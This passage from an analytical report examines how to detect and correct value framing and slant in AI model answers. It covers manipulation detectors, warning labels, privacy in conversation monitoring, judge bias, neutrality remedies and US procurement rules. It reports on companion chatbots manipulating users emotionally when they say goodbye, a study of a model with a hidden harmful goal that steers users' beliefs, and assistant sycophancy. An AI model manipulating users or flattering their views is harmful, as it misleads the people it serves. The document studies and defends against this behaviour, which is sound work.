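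Scores on such datasets can be very misleading about performance in deployment. *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) tested GPT-4o on film dialogues whose labels all three reviewers had agreed on. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o caught 91% to 98% of the manipulative dialogues, and 73% to 77% of its flags were correct. But well over half of the dialogues were manipulative, and the published figures imply that GPT-4o also flagged 43% to 77% of the harmless ones. If only 1 in 200 conversations were manipulative, the same error rates would mean that about 1% of its flags or fewer were correct. Newer models are probably better, but a developer should ask for the false alarm rate on ordinary conversations before relying on any of them.

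*CogManip* (2026) comes closer to monitoring an assistant. A simulated user had 13,000 four-turn conversations with 13 models, and AI judges scored each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. Human annotators also labelled 300 conversations, but the researchers selected these using the judges' scores, so agreement between the annotators and the judges is weak evidence of the judges' accuracy on a random sample. Akbulut and colleagues object to simulated users more fundamentally, arguing that manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind.

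*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) shows that the task is much easier when researchers look at one moment in a conversation. A language model playing a user chatted with companion apps for four exchanges and then said goodbye. People coded the 1,200 replies to the goodbye for tactics such as ignoring it or implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. A reviewer of value framing could code only the opening sentence of each answer, or only the follow-up question.

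These datasets cover guilt, shaming and similar tactics, so a detector trained on them would miss most value framing.

### Highlighting rhetoric for readers

A monitor can also show its findings to users as they read. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes software that underlines loaded language, selective quotation and similar problems, with a one-line explanation for each. The software would split a text into stated and implied claims, retrieve the cited sources, run classifiers, and flag only the problems that are serious and clear enough to mention. Writers could also run it on their own drafts. Arizona State University's *When facts aren't enough* describes Skeptik, an existing browser tool that helps readers notice flawed reasoning that fact-checking would miss.

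Forethought estimates that an hour's reading contains 600 sentences. With five calls to a model per sentence and 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per call, that comes to 3 million tokens, which would have cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars at December 2025 prices. Forethought therefore suggests starting with high-stakes readers, such as policy analysts and journalists, or with texts that many people will read.

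Underlining can't fully show value framing, because software can't underline what an answer leaves out. A note that the answer doesn't discuss safety would be more useful than a highlight on the word "cost".

There is good evidence that accurate warnings can protect people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 US adults sought advice from a model with a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing them towards risky investments. For about half of them, the chat window labelled the model's tactics and hidden motives from the third reply on. Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the model's goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them.

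The labels were accurate because the model had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When Smith and colleagues tried a classifier that saw only the text, it barely agreed with two human annotators (kappas of 0.01 to 0.11), who agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). The experiment therefore shows only what correct warnings can do. If most warnings were wrong, they might mainly teach people to distrust good answers.

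Even with these labels on screen, fewer than 5% of users' messages challenged the model's motives, so a developer that relies on users to report manipulation will hear about very little of it.

### Privacy

Monitoring real conversations means processing things people wrote in confidence, and sorting users by their political views creates another sensitive record. Anthropic's analysis tool, formerly called Clio, has a model describe each conversation without personal details, groups similar descriptions, drops small groups and summarises the rest. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a local copy of the tool to show that layered safeguards of this kind can still leak private information. They also report that Anthropic opened the tool to some outside researchers in an August 2026 pilot, and that a third-party audit failed to identify any users. In their view, the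 audit didn't consider a determined enough attacker.

*Urania* (2025) summarises conversations with differential privacy, a formal guarantee that the output would be almost equally likely if any one conversation were removed. It achieves this by adding random noise. For a simple count at a fairly strict setting, the noise typically changes the result by one or two, which is negligible among 17,400 answers. A single alert can't have this protection, because its purpose is to pick out one conversation. Test accounts avoid most of this problem, since no real user wrote the messages.

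### Cultural bias in the labels

Labels also depend on who assigns them. Friedman and colleagues analysed interviews with mothers in India in which one reason given for not feeding newborns colostrum, the first breast milk, was that it is "dirty". One labeller might call that an appeal to purity and another a concern for the baby's health. If an assistant tells a user to consider their parents' wishes, labellers in one country might call it pressure to conform and those in another might call it ordinary kindness.

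A value detector that is more accurate in one language than another can report a difference in the assistant's behavior where none exists. Suppose an assistant appeals to security in half of its answers in both English and Hindi, and the detector has a false alarm rate of 5% in both. If it catches 80% of the English appeals but only 60% of the Hindi ones, it will report 42.5% for English and 32.5% for Hindi. A larger sample would only make this false 10-point gap look more certain. The developer needs to measure the detector's error rates separately for each language, using answers labeled by native speakers.

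Findings about influence may not carry over between countries. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the UK, the US and India, so an emphasis that has little effect in one country still needs testing in another.

### Judges that share the assistant's slant

In both of Anthropic's large studies, Claude models labelled conversations with Claude, so the labelling models may have had the same slant as the assistant. Human checks help only if reviewers see answers that the labelling models passed as well as those they flagged.

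When a reader asked whether people would trust the models behind such tools not to be subtly biased, Forethought agreed that trust matters and expected developers to fix some problems as they emerged. It also recommended testing the models, and one of its proposed tests swaps the organisation or ideology attached to a position while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. A reviewer can test a judge this way by giving it two equally one-sided answers, one for the shelter and one against, and checking whether it rates them as equally one-sided.

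The reviewer can also check the judge with planted answers. The reviewer writes 200 answers, half stressing thrift and half stressing compassion, mixes them with the assistant's own, and counts how many of each kind the judge detects.

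## Choosing what to change when a problem is found

Monitoring may show that an assistant appeals to thrift in 78% of its answers about a shelter, or that it agrees with whoever is asking. The remedy to try first depends on the cause, because an operator's instruction is much easier to remove than an emphasis learned in training.

| Remedy | What it is meant to fix | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
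| Balanced answers that name the competing values | Missing or neglected values | Longer answers | Presents settled facts as open, or omits a value nobody listed |
| Instruction to be neutral | A general lean | A line in the prompt | The answer sounds neutral and keeps its emphasis |
| Retraining on matched prompts | Unequal treatment of two sides | High, and only the developer can do it | Misses emphasis that both sides receive |
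| Warnings | Users' unawareness of a slant | Very low | Users don't know what to discount |
| Value labels and settings | Hidden values | Someone has to measure the values | Wrong labels, or users who choose an assistant that agrees with them |
| Rival assistants or sources | Dependence on one frame | Users' time | The rival has the same lean |

### Balanced answers and neutrality instructions

The best evidence on balanced answers comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 issues that divide Americans over values, such as abortion and gun control. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. 7,434 people stated their positions on four issues and rated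 one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval for GPT-5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side of the issue | Liberal side of the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Switching from the default to the balanced answer raised approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.03 among liberals. Readers' approval averaged 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their own side, and the gap was much larger on a few issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Some readers objected to seeing the other side at all, and one wrote that school vouchers don't have two sides.

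These ratings measure what people like, not what changes their minds. In older framing experiments, opposing frames of similar strength tended to offset each other, which suggests that balanced answers should move opinion less than one-sided ones. A format with one paragraph for each of two sides could also easily omit a value in the shelter dispute, which involves at least three.

Instructing a model to be neutral takes even less work. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. The researchers' group, Polarization Research Lab, reported in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) that a simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived lean, especially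 among Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

Perceived slant is a limited measure, though, because a reader can't notice a consideration that isn't there. An assistant could add hedging, seem more neutral, and still open with the cost every time. I expect a specific instruction to work better than a general one, because a reviewer can check whether the model followed it. For the shelter, the instruction could be "Name the main values at stake, explain how the proposal serves or harms each, and vary the order." The reviewer should test it on emotionally or politically charged questions as well as calm ones, since Stray and colleagues found that approval was lower when the user's question was charged.

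### Retraining on matched prompts

For this remedy, the developer trains the model on two matched versions of each question and rewards it when the two answers are equally helpful. This should reduce sycophancy and unequal treatment. Because the training affects every product built on the model, a mistake in it would affect them all too.

There is little public evidence on how well it works. Developers report good scores on their own paired tests, but Stray and colleagues object that these tests are proprietary, use no human ratings and consider only a liberal–conservative slant, and that developers disclose few details of their methods. In Stray and colleagues' own data, positions on labour unions and the death penalty were largely unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide. A developer therefore needs a separate pair of prompts for each dispute, and should keep some disputes out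 of training to see whether the improvement extends to them.

Pairs alone can't correct an emphasis that both sides receive, such as the one on thrift. To change such an emphasis, the developer has to train towards a target, such as equal space for each value, and justify that target.

### Labels, settings and second opinions

A general warning is a weak remedy, since people in the writing experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues shifted their attitudes even when they knew the assistant was biased. Labels that identify particular values might do more. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels with 149 people, 73 from India and 76 from the US. Each wrote two short pieces, such as one about a favourite food or a request for leave, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue.

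Three of the four groups first saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", which the researchers had made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions in the World Values Survey. In the group that saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values, the AI supplied 23.8% of the final text, compared with 36.4% in the group with no chart. The other two groups answered the values questions before seeing the chart, and one of them saw its own answers next to the AI's. Neither differed significantly from the group with no chart, but the paper's headline figure, a 20% average reduction, includes both.

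Even the positive result is uncertain, because the statistical test seems to treat each person's two essays as independent. If people's reliance on the AI in one essay correlated at more than about 0.4 with their reliance in the other, the result would miss the researchers' own significance threshold. Most of GPT-4o's suggestions were also neutral towards the values on the chart, so the label may have worked as a general reminder to do one's own writing. Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people kept, not whether their opinions changed. A developer could reasonably try a label on a writing tool, but has little reason to expect one to correct a slanted answer about a shelter.

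Settings go further by letting users choose what the assistant stresses. A resident preparing for a budget meeting may want an answer about cost, and she knows what she has asked for. But people may also choose an assistant that agrees with them. Agreeing answers gained 0.06 in approval on average, which suggests that users would be mildly tempted to do this on most issues and strongly tempted on abortion. A fair default is still necessary, because anyone who never opens the settings will get it.

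A second assistant helps only if its emphasis is different. In Stray and colleagues' study, the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were all more popular with liberals, so switching between them might give a user the same frame twice. Asking the same assistant for the best case against its answer is quicker. For the shelter, reading a taxpayers' association and a homelessness charity would be better, because the user knows where each stands.

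### When equal space misleads

Giving each side equal space suits a disagreement about values but can misrepresent the evidence on a factual question. Suppose ten good studies had looked at crime around new shelters and nine had found no increase. An answer with one sentence for the nine and one for the tenth would give the impression of an even split, an error called false balance. The answer should report which way the evidence points and how strong it is.

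The studies couldn't settle whether a small risk near a school is worth accepting for 120 beds, so the assistant should describe each position in terms its supporters would accept. Stray and colleagues make the same distinction when they include whether to tax carbon among their issues but exclude whether the climate is changing.

Many questions mix facts and values. "Do shelters work?" is partly about what happens to the people who stay in them and partly about what counts as working, which could be nights indoors, permanent homes or savings for the city. The assistant has to separate these parts before it can treat either properly. A useful check is whether better evidence could end the disagreement between two sensible people, in which case the disagreement is factual. The reverse of false balance is also a mistake, as when an assistant says "research shows the city should build it" and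 so presents a value judgement as a finding.

### One answer, rewritten

Suppose police records show no rise in crime around the city's two existing shelters. Both answers below are invented. The slanted one is:

"The real question is what taxpayers get for their money. The city would spend $3 million a year, a staggering $25,000 a bed, and 280 vagrants would still be on the streets. Supporters say crime wouldn't rise, but neighbours say it would, and there's a school two streets away. Would you like to see what else $3 million could buy?"

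A better version would be:

"The shelter would have beds for 120 of the 400 people who sleep outdoors in the city. It would cost $3 million a year, or $25,000 a bed. The site is two streets from a school. Police records show no rise in crime around the city's two existing shelters, though two sites are too few to rule out a small increase. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether to build it. Some think getting people indoors comes first, some think the money could do more good elsewhere, and some don't want any added risk near a school. I can give you the best case for or against it."

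| In the slanted answer | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The real question is what taxpayers get for their money" | Cut | It states a ranking of values as if it were a fact. |
| "a staggering" | Cut, keeping the price per bed | The price is accurate. The adjective judges it for the reader. |
| "280 vagrants would still be on the streets" | Add the 120 beds and the total of 400, and change the label | The reader needs all three numbers to see what the shelter would do, and "vagrants" adds a judgement. |
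| Supporters' word against neighbours' on crime | Replace with the police records and their limits | This is a factual question, and equal space hides the evidence. |
| No value except money and a hint of safety | Add one clause for each of three positions | This is a disagreement about values, so similar space is fair. |
| Offer to list other uses of the money | Offer any of the topics, or a case for either side | The original offer leads the user to another answer about cost. |

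The rewrite is about twice as long, and someone still has to choose what comes first. Varying the order between conversations would at least mean that not every user reads about beds first. Some people will dislike the price per bed in any version, since participants in Stray and colleagues' study complained that cost-benefit analysis of moral problems felt dehumanising, but leaving it out would deprive other users of a fact they want.

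### Who decides what even-handed means

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that political neutrality has no clear definition, so "political bias", meaning a departure from it, has none either. Stray and colleagues propose a definition based on approval. First discard any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. Of those that remain, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Suppose supporters and opponents of the shelter give three answers these scores:

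- A: 0.75 and 0.50
- B: 0.68 and 0.66
- C: 0.60 and 0.60

C has no gap, but both sides prefer B, so C drops out. B then wins because its gap is smaller than A's.

This definition is easy to test and doesn't depend on a list of values. But people can approve of an answer that is wrong. Stray and colleagues expect each side to catch errors that favour the other, though they haven't tested this yet. The method also counts only the groups that someone thought to survey. The people sleeping outdoors would have no separate say in what counts as a neutral answer about them.

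Developers decide by default. Hall, writing for Free Systems, thinks this could lead to healthy competition between models with different views, or to a media system that billionaires control. Operators know their own purpose, and a city finance department can fairly ask for answers about cost if it tells users it has done so. Users know what they care about but can't see what an answer has left out. Governments answer to voters, but officials have an interest in what assistants tell people about them.

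### The US procurement rules

The US government has tried to set a standard through its purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget, explains how agencies should apply them.

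- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The split matches the one between factual and value disagreements. The exception matters for value framing because it seems to allow a finance department's assistant to stress thrift if users can see the instruction. The ban on building in judgements covers only intentional ones, so it wouldn't apply to a bias that training introduced without anyone noticing.

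Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must request basic documentation from vendors and a way for users to report bad outputs, and they may ask for system prompts and the results of tests with paired political prompts. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter about the rules. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and issued template contract language.

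The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies use, has softened its version. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, and tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes outputs more biased. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts on 6 November, and formal rulemaking is still to come. The executive order still applies to agencies regardless of what the clause omits.

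Supporters say the rules will make AI more trustworthy. OMB's director, Russell Vought, presented them that way in the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Even some critics want the government to test for bias. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that this part was hard to criticise. She objects that nobody has defined "ideological content", so officials could use the term to reject vendors whose answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the new wording leaves some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts did. In August, Will (2026) reported a more practical complaint from companies in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns,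 comments show*. A trade group had told GSA that contractors who run someone else's model can't guarantee its neutrality.

McSherry's objection is the strongest of these. Because the verdict depends on the baseline, an official who can choose the baseline after testing can fail almost any model. Publishing the questions, the baseline and the largest acceptable difference before testing would remove much of that discretion. It would also give vendors a standard they could comply with.

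### From finding to remedy

Developers should change one thing at a time and repeat the audit with new questions, since a model can improve on the old questions without improving in general. If the effect on users matters, developers also need to run an experiment that compares users of the old and new versions.

| Finding | First remedy | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Default lean: every user gets the same unjustified emphasis, with no operator instruction behind it | An instruction to name the neglected values; retraining towards a stated target if the lean persists | Compare answers to new questions with two baselines chosen in advance, and check that factual accuracy hasn't fallen |
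| Audience matching: users get different reasons for the same conclusion | Give everyone the same main considerations, and stop using memory to choose arguments on contested issues | Compare matched accounts, then triple the shelter's cost and see whether the conclusion changes |
| Operator instruction: the emphasis disappears without the operator's prompt | Delete the instruction, or show it to users if it has a legitimate purpose | Ask the same questions with and without it; if it stays, check that users can say what the assistant stresses |
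| Sycophancy: the conclusion follows the user's stated opinion | Retrain on prompts that differ only in that opinion | Swap the opinion on issues kept out of training, and check that the assistant still responds to new facts |
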